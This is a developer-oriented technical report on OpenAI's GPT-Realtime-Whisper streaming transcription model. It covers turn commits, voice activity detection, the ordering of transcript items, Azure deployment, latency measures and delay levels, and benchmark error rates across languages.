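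A developer's test supports the second account. *Gpt-realtime-whisper rejects turn_detection despite docs showing it as the canonical example*, a post on OpenAI's forum by the user beachdog, describes streaming audio to the model without sending a commit. The deltas arrived, but the `completed` event never did. This is only one report, but it agrees with OpenAI's *Voice activity detection (VAD)*, which tells developers using this model to send a commit "to finish each audio turn."

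The other wording probably dates from earlier models. In the forum thread *Realtime streaming transcription*, a developer's event list from a `gpt-4o-mini-transcribe` session shows that all the deltas came after the speaker had stopped talking. A user in *Realtime transcription messages flow is wrong* found that this happened because the server began transcribing only after a commit. OpenAI describes the events once for all its transcription models, so a sentence that was correct for the older ones could easily have stayed. It is still correct for `gpt-transcribe`, a 2026 model that waits for the commit even in a live session.

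OpenAI's Go sample gets the item's identifier from the `committed` event and ignores every delta that arrives before it. The sample still returns a correct final transcript, but a captioning program that copied this code would discard text that viewers are waiting for.

A transcription program should commit the last stretch of audio and wait for its `completed` event before disconnecting, or it may lose the final transcript. The `session.close` event makes the server finish any remaining work before closing, but OpenAI supports it only in translation sessions.

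### Deciding where a turn ends

The application has to decide when to commit the audio, because GPT-Realtime-Whisper can't use the service's voice activity detection. With many of OpenAI's other realtime models, this feature can commit the audio when the speaker pauses. *Client Secrets*, OpenAI's reference page for session settings, requires a null value for turn detection in GPT-Realtime-Whisper's transcription sessions. When beachdog enabled turn detection, following an example then in OpenAI's guide, the server returned the message "Turn detection is not supported for this transcription model."

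The easiest way to mark where a turn starts and ends is to give the speaker a push-to-talk button. Pressing it starts the audio, and releasing it sends the commit. The speaker can pause for five seconds to count boxes without splitting the sentence, and noise from a passing lorry won't start a new turn. People sometimes let go while still saying the last word, so it helps to keep recording for a fraction of a second after the release. A button also requires a free hand and a speaker willing to use it, which rules it out for most phone calls and conference speeches.

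Otherwise the application can run its own detector, a small program that classifies each moment of audio as speech or silence. The settings of OpenAI's server-side detector are a useful guide to what such a program needs. A threshold sets how loud a sound must be to count as speech. A silence duration, 500 milliseconds in OpenAI's example, sets how long a pause must last to end a turn. A padding setting, 300 milliseconds in the example, keeps some audio from before the detected start, because a detector may react only after the "Pl" of "Please" has passed. An application that streams all its audio doesn't need the padding, since the server already has that sound.

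The silence duration is hard to choose. Suppose the manager says "Please send fifteen boxes", pauses for 600 milliseconds and adds "to the office". A 500-millisecond limit produces two items, the first of which looks like a complete order with no destination. An 800-millisecond limit keeps the sentence together but makes every final transcript arrive 300 milliseconds later. OpenAI's semantic detection, which this model can't use either, estimates from the words whether the speaker has finished. An application could try the same by checking whether the partial transcript ends like a complete sentence.

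When a lecturer hardly ever pauses, captions keep appearing, but there is no final transcript until the application commits the audio. The application therefore also needs a maximum turn length.

Pipecat, a framework for building voice applications, leaves OpenAI's turn detection off by default in its component for OpenAI's live transcription. Developers who want OpenAI to detect the turns can use `gpt-4o-transcribe`, though OpenAI plans to shut that model down on 26 February 2027. Beachdog found that it accepted the same settings and sent a final transcript after each utterance.

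### Putting the turns back in order

OpenAI does not guarantee that final transcripts arrive in the order people spoke. The server may still be working on one item when the application commits the next, and a short item can finish first.

Suppose the manager says "Please send fifteen boxes to the office" and then, after a pause, "Cancel that."

| Time | Event | Item | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 s | `committed` | item_001 | |
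| 4.5 s | `committed` | item_002 | |
| 4.7 s | `completed` | item_002 | "Cancel that." |
| 4.9 s | `completed` | item_001 | "Please send fifteen boxes to the office." |

A program that adds each final transcript to the end of the page would record "Cancel that. Please send fifteen boxes to the office." The warehouse would then send boxes the manager no longer wants.

The application uses the identifiers to keep the transcripts in order. When the first `committed` event arrives, it reserves a line for item_001, and when the second arrives, it reserves the next line for item_002. It then puts each transcript on the line with the matching identifier, whenever the transcript arrives. The delta events have identifiers too, so the application can add late text for item_001 to the correct line even after item_002 is on the screen. If a `failed` event arrives, the application can mark that line as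 missing and stop waiting for it.

OpenAI also documents a `conversation.item.added` event, which the server sends after a commit. The event can include the preceding item's identifier, which gives the application a second way to reconstruct the order.

When two people talk at once into one microphone, both voices end up in the same item, so identifiers can't separate them. OpenAI's *Realtime translation* recommends a separate audio track for each person in conversations between speakers of different languages, and the same approach makes sense for transcription. Each speaker then has a separate session with its own identifiers, so the application must use its own clock to combine the transcripts.

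### Missing and conditional features

| Feature | GPT-Realtime-Whisper | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Free-text prompt | Not supported | Correct known names afterwards, or use the successor, which accepts prompts and keywords |
| Fine-tuning | Not supported | None within this model |
| Timestamps | No documented support | Time each turn in the application |
| Speaker labels | No documented support | One session per speaker |
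| Confidence values | Conditional | Have a person check important names and numbers |

The application can work out rough timestamps from the amount of audio it has sent. At 48,000 bytes per second, if it commits after 144,000 bytes, the turn ends 3 seconds into the stream. This gives the times of whole turns, which may be enough for meeting notes, but subtitles that highlight each word as it is spoken need more precise times.

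OpenAI's reference defines an event with the start time, end time and speaker label of each transcript segment. However, the reference covers many models, and nothing in it links this event to GPT-Realtime-Whisper. It recommends `gpt-4o-transcribe-diarize` for speaker labels and lists that model among the options for realtime sessions. But in its July migration guide, OpenAI says the model does not work in the Realtime API, so developers shouldn't count on it for live labels.

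An application can request log probabilities to gauge the model's confidence in its transcription. These are the natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the pieces of text it chose. A value of −0.11 means about 90%, and −0.69 means about 50%. If "fifteen" came back with −0.69, the application could highlight it for someone to check. OpenAI included GPT-Realtime-Whisper in its sample request for these values, but introduced the sample with "When log probabilities are available" and advised developers to have a fallback. It therefore makes sense to test whether the model returns them before designing a product around them.

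### Limits on audio and session length

OpenAI listed these limits in June 2026, before it reduced the number of usage tiers in October:

| Usage tier | Minutes of audio per minute |
|---|---|
| Free | Not supported |
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 350 |
| 3 | 650 |
| 4 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 1,300 |

A program that feeds in a recording can use up this allowance faster than a live microphone. Microsoft's sample code, for instance, waits only 50 milliseconds after sending each 100 milliseconds of audio, so it sends audio at up to twice real-time speed. Fifty programs running at that speed would use the whole tier 1 allowance.

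OpenAI's *Realtime conversations* gives the maximum length of a Realtime session as 60 minutes. The guide is about conversation sessions, but it states the limit in general terms, so developers should plan for it in transcription too. Captioning a full-day conference would then take several sessions. The application could open each new connection before the old one expires, commit the last turn, and switch over during a pause.

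### Running beside a voice agent or a translation

In a voice-agent session, a speech-to-speech model answers the caller. If the business also wants a transcript, the application can name a transcription model in the session's settings, and that model processes the caller's audio separately. OpenAI warns that the transcript may arrive before or after the agent's reply and may differ from the agent's interpretation of the audio.

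The ban on turn detection seems to apply only to dedicated transcription sessions. OpenAI states it only for those sessions, and Pydantic's *Azure Realtime* documents a Python library for connecting voice agents to Azure that uses GPT-Realtime-Whisper as its default transcription model and also offers automatic turn detection. In a voice agent, then, the service can detect the end of each turn for the speech-to-speech model, and the transcription model can use the same boundary.

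Unlike a transcription session, a translation session has its own address and runs continuously. The application makes no commits and keeps sending audio even during silences. OpenAI provides two streams of text, one in the speaker's language and one in the target language. Microsoft describes pairing GPT-Realtime-Whisper with GPT-Realtime-Translate to get the original-language transcript. Each target language needs its own translation session, but one transcript of the original speech is enough for all of them.

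### Availability on Microsoft Azure

Microsoft added GPT-Realtime-Whisper to its Azure documentation in May 2026, but customers had trouble using it for at least the first month. In *Azure OpenAI*, a question posted on Microsoft's support forum on 12 May, Umar (2026) reported that live transcription during a voice conversation worked on OpenAI's platform but not on Azure. A Microsoft moderator replied the next day that Azure did not yet support this. Both called the model "gpt-4o-realtime-whisper", which is not its name, so there is slight doubt that the reply refers to GPT-Realtime-Whisper.

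*Azure OpenAI Realtime API + gpt-realtime-whisper* (Autin, June 2026) describes three attempts to get a transcript. Azure let Autin deploy the model, which means setting up a copy for one's own account, but rejected a connection that named it. Autin then connected with a speech-to-speech model and requested a transcription session, which Azure also rejected. The third attempt used an older preview interface, which created a session but then redirected the program to an address that did not exist.

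OpenAI also rejects transcription settings on a connection that names a model, so the second failure does not show a difference between the two companies. Autin did not report trying OpenAI's recommended route, `intent=transcription` with no model name, on Azure's general interface. The tests show that Microsoft's instructions were inadequate in June, but not whether any dedicated transcription session could have worked.

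By September, Pydantic treated GPT-Realtime-Whisper as the normal choice for transcribing callers in Azure voice sessions, which suggests the feature Umar wanted had become available. In October, OpenAI's entry in the Azure catalogue listed the model as generally available in Canada Central, France Central and India South. Autin's account was in France Central, so location probably didn't cause the June errors.

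Code written for OpenAI's platform needs a change to work on Azure. OpenAI expects the model's name in the transcription settings, but Microsoft requires the name the customer gave the deployment. If a customer deploys the model as "shop-captions", the application must send "shop-captions". If no deployment matches, every turn returns a `DeploymentNotFound` error, according to Pydantic.

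## Latency and the delay setting

OpenAI calls GPT-Realtime-Whisper a low-latency model, but people use "latency" for several different waits. A service can be quick by one measure and slow by another, so a latency figure means little unless you know when the measurement starts and ends.

### The waits within one sentence

The timeline below uses the invented times from the earlier example and adds the moments when the shop manager finishes certain words.

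| Time | The manager | The application |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | starts speaking | |
| 0.4 s | finishes "Please" | |
| 0.9 s | finishes "send" | |
| 1.4 s | | receives "Please send" |
| 1.9 s | finishes "boxes" | |
| 2.3 s | | receives " fifteen boxes" |
| 3.0 s | finishes "office" | |
| 3.1 s | | sends the commit |
| 3.4 s | | receives " to the office" |
| 3.6 s | | receives the final transcript |

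The first delta arrives 1.4 seconds after speech starts, so the manager waits that long for a sign that the microphone works. This time depends partly on the speaker, because someone who begins with a long "um" gives the model nothing to write.

People reading captions notice how far each word lags behind the speech. Picovoice, which sells speech software, calls this lag "word emission latency" in its *Real-time Transcription Benchmark*. In the example, it is 0.5 seconds for "send" and 0.4 seconds for "boxes". It is one second for "please", because that word arrives in the same delta as "send".

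The time to the final transcript matters most to a program that has to act on the complete sentence. Here it is 0.6 seconds from the end of speech, or 0.5 seconds from the commit. The figures are close because the manager used a push-to-talk button. If the application had instead waited for 500 milliseconds of silence, it would have sent the commit at 3.5 seconds and received the final transcript at about 4.0. The wait would then be 1.0 seconds from the end of speech but still 0.5 seconds from the commit, and a company could publish either number as its latency.

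### Network delay

Audio has to travel to OpenAI's servers, and the text has to travel back. If each trip takes 40 milliseconds, every wait in the timeline grows by 80 milliseconds. The travel time also varies, which is called jitter, and some data packets get lost on the way.

*How OpenAI delivers low-latency voice AI at scale* (Zhang and McDonald, 2026), published three days before the model's launch, describes how OpenAI reduces these problems for WebRTC connections. OpenAI placed entry points around the world, so a user's audio leaves the public internet at a nearby one and travels the rest of the way on OpenAI's own network. Zhang and McDonald expect this to reduce latency, jitter and packet loss, but they give no measurements in milliseconds.

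A transcript can take hundreds of milliseconds to arrive even over a short network path. *Realtime API Transcription Feedback*, a developer's July 2026 post on OpenAI's forum, reports timings from a connection with a round trip of about 4 milliseconds to the edge of OpenAI's network. The first text arrived 240 milliseconds after the commit, and the final transcript arrived 527 milliseconds after it. Nearly all of that time must have passed inside OpenAI's systems.

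The developer was transcribing short utterances in a voice-agent session and did not name the transcription model. The model was probably not GPT-Realtime-Whisper, because it sent no text before the commit, even during a long dictation. The timings are therefore a guide to OpenAI's service in general, and GPT-Realtime-Whisper could be faster or slower.

### The slow cases

An average hides the occasional long wait, so testers often report the median and the 95th percentile (P95). Half of all turns are faster than the median, and 95% are faster than the P95.

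In *Benchmarking STT for Voice Agents*, Daily, the company behind Pipecat, tested ten services on 1,000 recordings of people speaking English, measuring the time from the end of speech to the last piece of final text. Slow cases matter so much in conversation because, according to Daily, a good voice agent has to transcribe a question, work out an answer and start speaking in under a second. A transcript that takes a second leaves no time for the other steps.

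Pipecat's *STT Benchmark* shows how much services can differ in their slowest cases. Its early-2026 entry for OpenAI used an older model, since GPT-Realtime-Whisper did not exist yet. That model had a median latency of 637 milliseconds, a P95 of 965 and a P99 of 1,655. Deepgram, a speech recognition specialist, had 247, 298 and 326. One OpenAI turn in a hundred took more than two and a half times as long as the median, while Deepgram's P99 was only about a third above its median.

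Slow turns are also more common than "5%" suggests. If each turn has a 5% chance of exceeding the P95, and the turns are independent, the chance that at least one turn in a 20-turn call will do so is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

So most callers would experience at least one.

Some services make this worse because they never confirm that a transcript is complete. An application then has to wait a fixed time in case more text is coming. Daily generally uses the P95 to set that wait, so every turn takes as long as a slow one. GPT-Realtime-Whisper's `completed` event should avoid this, because the application can continue once the event arrives for a committed item.

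### The five delay levels

Developers can trade some speed for accuracy with the `delay` field in the transcription settings. In its guide, OpenAI suggests a starting point for each level:

| Level | Suggested use |
|---|---|
| `minimal` | Interactions where speed matters most |
| `low` | Live captions that need to appear quickly |
| `medium` | A balance of speed and accuracy |
| `high` | Uses where accuracy matters more than immediate display |
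| `xhigh` | Work that can tolerate the longest delay |

A higher delay level lets the model hear more audio before it writes, which can lower the error rate because later sound helps to identify earlier words. The benefit is probably largest on difficult recordings, as it was for Mistral's Voxtral Realtime, so a developer transcribing calls over bad phone lines has more reason to raise the level than one transcribing clean studio audio.

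OpenAI doesn't give a fixed number of milliseconds for any level, and its guide doesn't name a default. OpenAI warns that the exact delay can vary with the model's configuration. The warning was still in the guide in November 2026, though by then the guide recommended GPT-Live-Transcribe and listed the same five levels for it. OpenAI's documentation gives no basis for assuming that `xhigh` means 2.4 seconds, the longest delay Mistral trained for, or that `high` is twice as long as `medium`.

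A developer can test the five delay levels with a recording in which the end time of each word is known. The test program plays the recording to the model at normal speed, logs when the delta containing each word arrives, and subtracts the word's end time to get the latency. Repeating this at each level gives its median and P95 latency, and comparing the final transcripts with a correct one gives the error rates. OpenAI advises developers to set their targets for speed and accuracy before tuning. It also advises them not to rely on synthetic speech, and to include long sessions, background noise, accents and speakers who switch languages. Transcripts that arrive empty, cut short or late should be counted separately, because a single error rate can hide them.

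The delay level may not affect when the final transcript arrives. The developer on OpenAI's forum also tried GPT-Live-Transcribe on the day of its release and found that a higher level made the partial text start later, while the final transcript took about as long at every level. A plausible reason is that no more audio is coming for that turn after a commit, so the model has nothing left to wait for.

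These early experiments used short utterances and the successor model. But if GPT-Realtime-Whisper works the same way, an application that ignores partial text could use `xhigh` without making users wait longer. It would be worth testing whether `xhigh` also makes the final transcript more accurate.

A high delay level can make partial text useless for short replies. "Cancel that" takes less than a second to say, so if the model waits longer than that before writing, the speaker sees no text until after the commit.

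### How Artificial Analysis tests streaming models

The most detailed public comparison that includes GPT-Realtime-Whisper is AA-WER Streaming, which Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent firm that tests AI models, announced on 1 June. It uses about eight hours of English audio from three sources:

| Source | Type of speech | Recordings | Total length | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-AgentTalk | Requests to voice agents | 469 | about 250 minutes | 50% |
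| VoxPopuli | European Parliament speeches | 628 | about 119 minutes | 25% |
| Earnings22 | Companies' calls with investors | 6 | about 115 minutes | 25% |

Artificial Analysis keeps the AgentTalk recordings private, so developers can't train a model on them. It corrected the public transcripts of the other two sets by hand. In June, it cut all the investor calls into pieces of about 30 seconds for the streaming test, at pauses where possible, according to its *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology*. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how a model performs on an hour of continuous speech.

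The test program sends the audio at normal speed, usually 20 milliseconds at a time. When a separate voice activity detector, Silero VAD, detects the end of speech, the program signals the service to finalise the text. For GPT-Realtime-Whisper, this presumably means sending a commit. Timing starts once the program has sent both the last of the speech and the signal. The test records the time until the first partial transcript arrives after the signal, and the time until the first final one does. Both times include network delay.

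The name "Time to First Partial" is easy to misread because Artificial Analysis starts timing when speech ends. In the shop manager's timeline, the first delta arrives at 1.4 seconds, but it wouldn't count because the manager is still speaking. The measurement would run from 3.1 seconds to 3.4, when " to the office" arrives, for a time of 0.3 seconds. The time to the final transcript would be 0.5 seconds. Since the benchmark measures how quickly a service finishes, a model that sent no text during the sentence could still do well on it.

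Artificial Analysis calculates the final error rate by joining all the final text and comparing it with the correct transcript. For the partial error rate, it uses the text the service had already finalised plus the first partial transcript after the signal. Before comparing, it standardises the format of both texts using a program OpenAI wrote for the original Whisper and many rules Artificial Analysis added. "15 boxes" and "fifteen boxes" count as the same, but leaving the dollar sign off "$50" is an error.

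Artificial Analysis does not state which delay level it used for GPT-Realtime-Whisper. Its policy is to use each provider's publicly recommended configuration for voice agents. That could mean more than one level here, because OpenAI's guide suggests `minimal` for the most time-sensitive interactions but leaves the setting out of its basic sample code. Results at another level might show a different balance of speed and accuracy. Artificial Analysis also gives models that accept prompts a short instruction to transcribe word for word. GPT-Realtime-Whisper doesn't accept prompts, so it did not receive this instruction.

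### Results in June 2026

GPT-Realtime-Whisper had a word error rate of 7.5% in the first partial transcript and 5.1% in the final one. The table compares it with some of the other models in the announcement. A dash means that the announcement gives no time.

| Model | First partial: errors | First partial: time | Final: errors | Final: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 Realtime | 3.65% | 0.13 s | 3.64% | 0.14 s |
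| Cartesia Ink-2 | 4.33% | 0.07 s | 3.66% | 0.09 s |
| Deepgram Nova-3 Realtime | 6.69% | 0.06 s | 6.7% | 0.06 s |
| Deepgram Flux | 7.36% | 0.02 s | 7.36% | 0.02 s |
| GPT-Realtime-Whisper | 7.5% | – | 5.1% | – |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe Realtime | 9.6% | – | 5.3% | – |

The figures for Ink-2 are for the version that relies on the application to signal the end of a turn, as GPT-Realtime-Whisper does. The version that detects the end of a turn itself had the most accurate final transcripts of any model in the test, with an error rate of 3.59%, but took 0.21 seconds.

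GPT-Realtime-Whisper's final transcripts were more accurate than Nova-3's, but its first partial transcripts were less accurate. Scribe v2 Realtime made fewer errors than either model in both types of transcript, and its first partial transcripts were as accurate as its final ones.

The announcement gives no latency for GPT-Realtime-Whisper, but its list of the fastest models implies that the model took at least 0.06 seconds to return a final transcript. Flux was fastest, followed by Nova-3 and another service, Soniox, at 0.06 seconds each. Flux also returned the first partial transcripts soonest, with slightly fewer errors in them than GPT-Realtime-Whisper. A developer who cares only about that first text would do better with Flux, at least on this audio. Artificial Analysis charts the times to first partial and final transcripts in its regularly updated *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider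 Leaderboard*.

### Acting on the first text

On average, final transcripts in the test were only about 0.7 percentage points more accurate than first partials. GPT-Realtime-Whisper improved by 2.4 points, and its final transcripts had nearly a third fewer errors than its first partials. Only Voxtral improved more, by 4.3 points.

Some of those errors may be words that had not arrived yet. Artificial Analysis warns against comparing the two rates directly, because the first partial usually reflects an earlier point in the model's output. Suppose the first text after the commit brings the transcript only as far as "Please send fifteen boxes to". Every word is right, but the two missing words count as deletions, so the error rate is 2 / 7, or 28.6%.

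A rough calculation shows how few missing words it would take. At 150 words a minute, the AgentTalk recordings average about 80 words, the parliamentary ones about 28 and the pieces of investor calls about 75. If every first partial lacked just its last word, the weighted error rate would rise by

0.5 × 1/80 + 0.25 × 1/28 + 0.25 × 1/75 ≈ 1.9%

An average of about 1.3 missing words per recording would therefore account for the whole 2.4-point gap. Voxtral's larger gap fits this explanation if the tested version works like Voxtral Realtime, which outputs each word after a deliberate delay. Artificial Analysis has not published how many errors were missing words and how many were wrong words, so the calculation shows only that missing words could explain the gap.

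If a program acts on the first partial transcript, a missing ending can be as harmful as a wrong word. The text might stop at "Please send fifteen boxes to", before the destination, or include "Send fifteen boxes" without the correction "no, fifty". At the measured error rates, a 20-word request averages 1.5 errors in the first partial and about 1.0 in the final transcript.

Artificial Analysis suggests using the first partial for simple tasks such as recognising "yes" or "no". A program can also use it to start work early. If the manager's partial transcript contains "fifteen boxes", the program could check the stock immediately but wait for the `completed` event before placing the order. If the final transcript contains "fifty" instead, the program discards the first result and checks the stock again.

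The time this saves depends on the gap between the two transcripts. In the forum developer's test of OpenAI's older transcription, the last partial was usually identical to the final transcript and arrived 200 to 300 milliseconds sooner, but the application couldn't tell it was the last one until the final transcript arrived. The developer concluded that partial text was little use for short utterances. A program that can easily discard its early work could still benefit from acting on partial text, but one that sends payments should wait for the final transcript.

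The gap matters less for captions because the viewer sees the missing words a moment later, and the application can replace the line if the final transcript differs.

### Later results on the same benchmark

Other companies have since moved further ahead. On 26 August, Artificial Analysis reported that Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe Live had a 4.0% error rate and returned its final transcript 0.40 seconds after speech ended (quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Google Gemini 3.5 Transcribe lands #5 on AA-WER*, 2026). Google's *Intelligent transcription with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe* reports a 70% improvement in latency over the company's previous model, Chirp 3. If both figures describe the same test, Chirp 3 took about 1.3 seconds, so a large company's streaming service could be more than ten times slower than the leaders.

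Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming took first place on 1 October. Le Fil IA's *Microsoft AI lance MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming, modèle de transcription vocale en temps réel* (2026) lists the results for several of the 38 models then on the leaderboard:

| Model | Final: errors | Final: time |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming | 2.5% | 0.13 s |
| xAI Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0 | 2.7% | 0.49 s |
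| Meta Muse Voice Transcribe | 3.1% | 0.16 s |
| Cartesia Ink-2 | 4.0% | 0.07 s |

Microsoft's model also had an error rate of 2.5% at the first partial, after 0.12 seconds. A program could act on that text with no measured loss of accuracy. GPT-Realtime-Whisper's June error rate at the first partial was three times as high.

Error rates from June and October may not be directly comparable. Both versions of Ink-2 had error rates of 3.7% or lower in June, but the October figure is 4.0%. Cartesia may have changed the model, or the test conditions may have changed. Artificial Analysis has adjusted its formatting rules and now runs some models on complete investor calls instead of 30-second pieces. A difference of a few tenths of a point between the two dates therefore means little, but the gap between 5.1% and 2.5% is probably too large to come from such changes alone.

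### In what sense the model is low-latency

The description is fair compared with OpenAI's earlier transcription models, which sent text only after a commit or a detected pause. If a lecturer speaks for a minute without stopping, a viewer using an earlier model sees no text for that minute, while GPT-Realtime-Whisper sends deltas as the lecturer speaks. In June OpenAI recommended it as the "lowest-latency streaming transcription path", which is reasonable advice for choosing among OpenAI's own models.

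At least three models returned final transcripts as quickly as GPT-Realtime-Whisper or more quickly in June, so the evidence does not support reading "low-latency" as a claim to be faster than competitors. *Independent speech-to-text benchmarks for voice agents* (Lange, 2026) also reports that, in Pipecat's benchmark, AssemblyAI's Universal-3.5 Pro Realtime reached the final transcript faster than OpenAI, with a median of 282 milliseconds and a P95 of 354 milliseconds. Lange wrote the article for AssemblyAI, which sells a competing service. Its accuracy table includes GPT-Realtime-Whisper and an older OpenAI model, but Lange did not give a separate time for either. A wait somewhat longer than 282 milliseconds could still feel quick in conversation, but a 900-millisecond wait would not.

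For live captions, how far each word lags behind the speaker matters more, but neither Artificial Analysis nor Pipecat measures this. Picovoice measures it for services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, its own software and several free programs, but not for GPT-Realtime-Whisper. Developers who need that figure have to measure it themselves at their chosen delay level.

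## Accuracy and kinds of error

OpenAI published its first error rates for GPT-Realtime-Whisper on 28 July 2026, when it introduced the successor and compared the two.

### OpenAI's own figures

OpenAI's *GPT-Live-Transcribe and GPT-Transcribe*, a post on its developer forum, gives error rates for GPT-Realtime-Whisper and GPT-Live-Transcribe on two sets of recordings. IT之家's *OpenAI引入两种转录模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same launch, gives OpenAI's figures for `whisper-1` and GPT-Transcribe, a new model for finished recordings.

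| Model | Common Voice, 22 languages | Real-world recordings, nine languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Transcribe | 19.27% | 8.98% |
| GPT-Live-Transcribe | 19.70% | 9.60% |
| GPT-Realtime-Whisper | 20.33% | 11.65% |
| `whisper-1` | 40.37% | 15.21% |

Common Voice is a public collection of short sentences that volunteers read aloud. OpenAI's post names the other set, the Real-World Audio Recording benchmark, but does not describe it.

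Dividing the difference between two rates by the older model's rate gives the relative improvement. On Common Voice, GPT-Realtime-Whisper improved on `whisper-1` by

(40.37 − 20.33) / 40.37 = 49.6%

so it made about half as many errors. On the real-world recordings it made 23.4% fewer. GPT-Live-Transcribe then made 3.1% fewer errors than GPT-Realtime-Whisper on Common Voice and 17.6% fewer on the real-world recordings. For GPT-Transcribe the reductions are 5.2% and 22.9%, but it doesn't have to write while someone is still talking.

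The four rows probably come from the same tests, since the benchmark names and the numbers of languages match, but neither announcement lists the languages or explains the scoring. OpenAI writes "transcription error rate" instead of "word error rate", perhaps because it counted characters in some languages. The post calls the older model "GPT-Realtime-Whisper-1". Developers can't select that name in the API, but it almost certainly refers to GPT-Realtime-Whisper.

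### Why one model can score 5% and 20%

In June, Artificial Analysis measured an error rate of 5.1% in GPT-Realtime-Whisper's final transcripts, a quarter of the rate OpenAI gives for Common Voice. Other models also have higher error rates on Common Voice. According to The Decoder's *GPT Transcribe improves on its predecessor*, GPT-Transcribe's error rate is 3.31% in Artificial Analysis's test of finished recordings and almost six times as high on Common Voice.

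Language accounts for part of this. Artificial Analysis uses only English, for which developers have plenty of training data. An average over 22 languages can hide very uneven results. A model with an error rate of 5% in half of them and 35% in the other half would average 20%.

The error rate also depends on the microphone. In *VibeVoice-ASR-Streaming Technical Report*, Tu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-Realtime-Whisper on English meetings from the AMI research collection. The model's error rate was 29.64% with sound from the speakers' headsets and 43.90% with sound from one distant microphone. Even the headset figure is nearly six times Artificial Analysis's result, probably because people in meetings interrupt each other and abandon sentences halfway through.

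Changing the scoring rules can also more than double the error rate for the same transcripts. For *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) streamed 73 English messages to the model and scored the transcripts in several ways. One person had read the messages from a script in a quiet room, sometimes repeating or correcting a word.

| How the researchers scored the 73 messages | Error rate |
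|---|---|
| Against the words the reader actually said | 5.0% |
| Against the script, after standardising numbers and spelling | 7.0% |
| Against the script, with numbers as written | 8.2% |
| Against the script, also counting capitals and punctuation | 11.9% |

The first row is the most relevant to someone who wants a faithful record of a hearing, and the last row to someone who dictates emails and sends them unedited.

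Artificial Analysis uses scoring rules that keep error rates low, such as ignoring "uh" and "um" and treating British and American spellings as equal. These rules are reasonable for its purpose. Its corrections to the public transcripts also affect the rates. In one European Parliament speech, the original reference left out "Thank you" before a 16-word sentence, so a perfect transcript would have been scored as having two insertions, an error rate of 2 / 16, or 12.5%.

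Counting characters instead of words can change the error rate even more. Suppose the model transcribes the shop manager's request as "Please send fifteen boxes to the offices", with "offices" instead of "office". One word in seven is wrong, so the word error rate is 14.3%. The model added one letter to the original 33, so the character error rate, ignoring spaces, is 3.0%.

Testers usually count errors by character rather than by word in Chinese and Japanese, because written Chinese and Japanese have no spaces between words. A program that splits text only at spaces would treat a whole sentence as one word, so a single wrong character would give an error rate of 100% for that sentence. The unit also matters in Arabic, which does have spaces. Mansoor and colleagues found that the systems they tested on Modern Standard Arabic had word error rates between 2.6% and 14.3% and character error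 rates between 0.5% and 4.3%.

### Results for single languages

Two outside tests give results for GPT-Realtime-Whisper in individual languages. Mansoor and colleagues used 20 short clips for each language or dialect other than English, mostly of people reading sentences aloud, while Tu and colleagues used recorded conversations and meetings. An asterisk marks languages in which the researchers counted characters.

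| Language | Short clips | Conversations or meetings |
|---|---|---|
| English | 8.2% | 20.66% to 43.90% |
| German | 3.2% | 33.25% |
| French | 7.2% | 27.90% |
| Spanish | 3.9% to 7.9% | 14.88% |
| Italian | – | 28.41% |
| Portuguese | – | 38.86% |
| Russian | – | 20.55% |
| Hindi | 11.8% | – |
| Urdu | 12.3% | – |
| Arabic, Modern Standard | 7.1% | – |
| Arabic, Saudi | 28.9% | – |
| Arabic, Emirati | 55.9% | – |
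| Mandarin* | 6.8% | 45.86% to 49.84% |
| Japanese* | – | 36.50% |
| Korean* | – | 24.98% |

The kind of speech often matters more than the language. German has the lowest error rate in the table for short clips, but its rate in conversation is ten times as high. That is more than double the rate for Spanish conversation. With only 20 clips per language, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

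Tu and colleagues tested their own Microsoft model, which averaged a 24.66% error rate across the conversations and meetings, compared with 39.31% for GPT-Realtime-Whisper. They had trained their model partly on other recordings from several of the same collections, which gave it an advantage. However, Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe Live averaged 25.23%, so Microsoft's choice of test can't fully explain GPT-Realtime-Whisper's poor result.

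All eleven systems that Mansoor and colleagues tested had high error rates on Emirati Arabic, ranging from 48.8% to 61.8% at default settings. Arabic dialects have no standard spelling, so some of these errors may be acceptable spellings that differ from the reference. Error rates varied much more on Urdu. Several systems wrote it mostly in the Hindi script, and one used Latin letters, which makes nearly every word wrong for an Urdu reader. GPT-Realtime-Whisper used the Urdu script and had the lowest Urdu error rate of the eleven.

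The model also handles changes of language fairly well. Mansoor and colleagues made 400 recordings by joining two clips in different languages, and counted a language as lost if the system transcribed less than 20% of its words. GPT-Realtime-Whisper lost a language in 11% of the recordings, while `whisper-1` lost one in about 90%. On recordings that were half English, with the language hint set to English, GPT-Realtime-Whisper lost a language in 12%, while Deepgram's Nova-3 nearly always dropped the other language. A call centre whose customers sometimes switch languages can therefore send GPT-Realtime-Whisper a hint without much risk of losing half the call. However, the joined clips had a pause at each switch, and speech that mixes languages within a sentence may be harder to transcribe.

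These outside results are less favorable to the successor, GPT-Live-Transcribe, than OpenAI's claims are. In the nine-language conversation test, its average error rate was 33.82%, compared with 27.33% for GPT-Realtime-Whisper. In Mansoor and colleagues' short clips, excluding Urdu, both models averaged 14.0%. The delay setting could explain part of the disagreement. When Mansoor and colleagues changed GPT-Live-Transcribe from `low` to `minimal`, its error rate rose from 7.4% to 9.3% on quiet English and from 9.4% to 14.5% on French, while the wait for the final transcript stayed about the same. They did not vary the setting for GPT-Realtime-Whisper, so the size of the effect in that model is unknown.

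### The "12.5% lower" figure for Indian languages

In the part of its launch post about GPT-Realtime-Translate, OpenAI quotes BolnaAI's report of a "12.5% lower" word error rate for Hindi, Tamil and Telugu. The figure is not a result for GPT-Realtime-Whisper.

Even for that model, the figure is hard to use because BolnaAI does not give the underlying error rates. A fall from 16% to 14% is a 12.5% reduction, and so is a fall from 40% to 35%. Mansoor and colleagues' 11.8% is a better guide to GPT-Realtime-Whisper's error rate in Hindi, although Gemini's rate on the same clips was only 3.1%. Neither Mansoor's team nor Tu's tested Tamil or Telugu.

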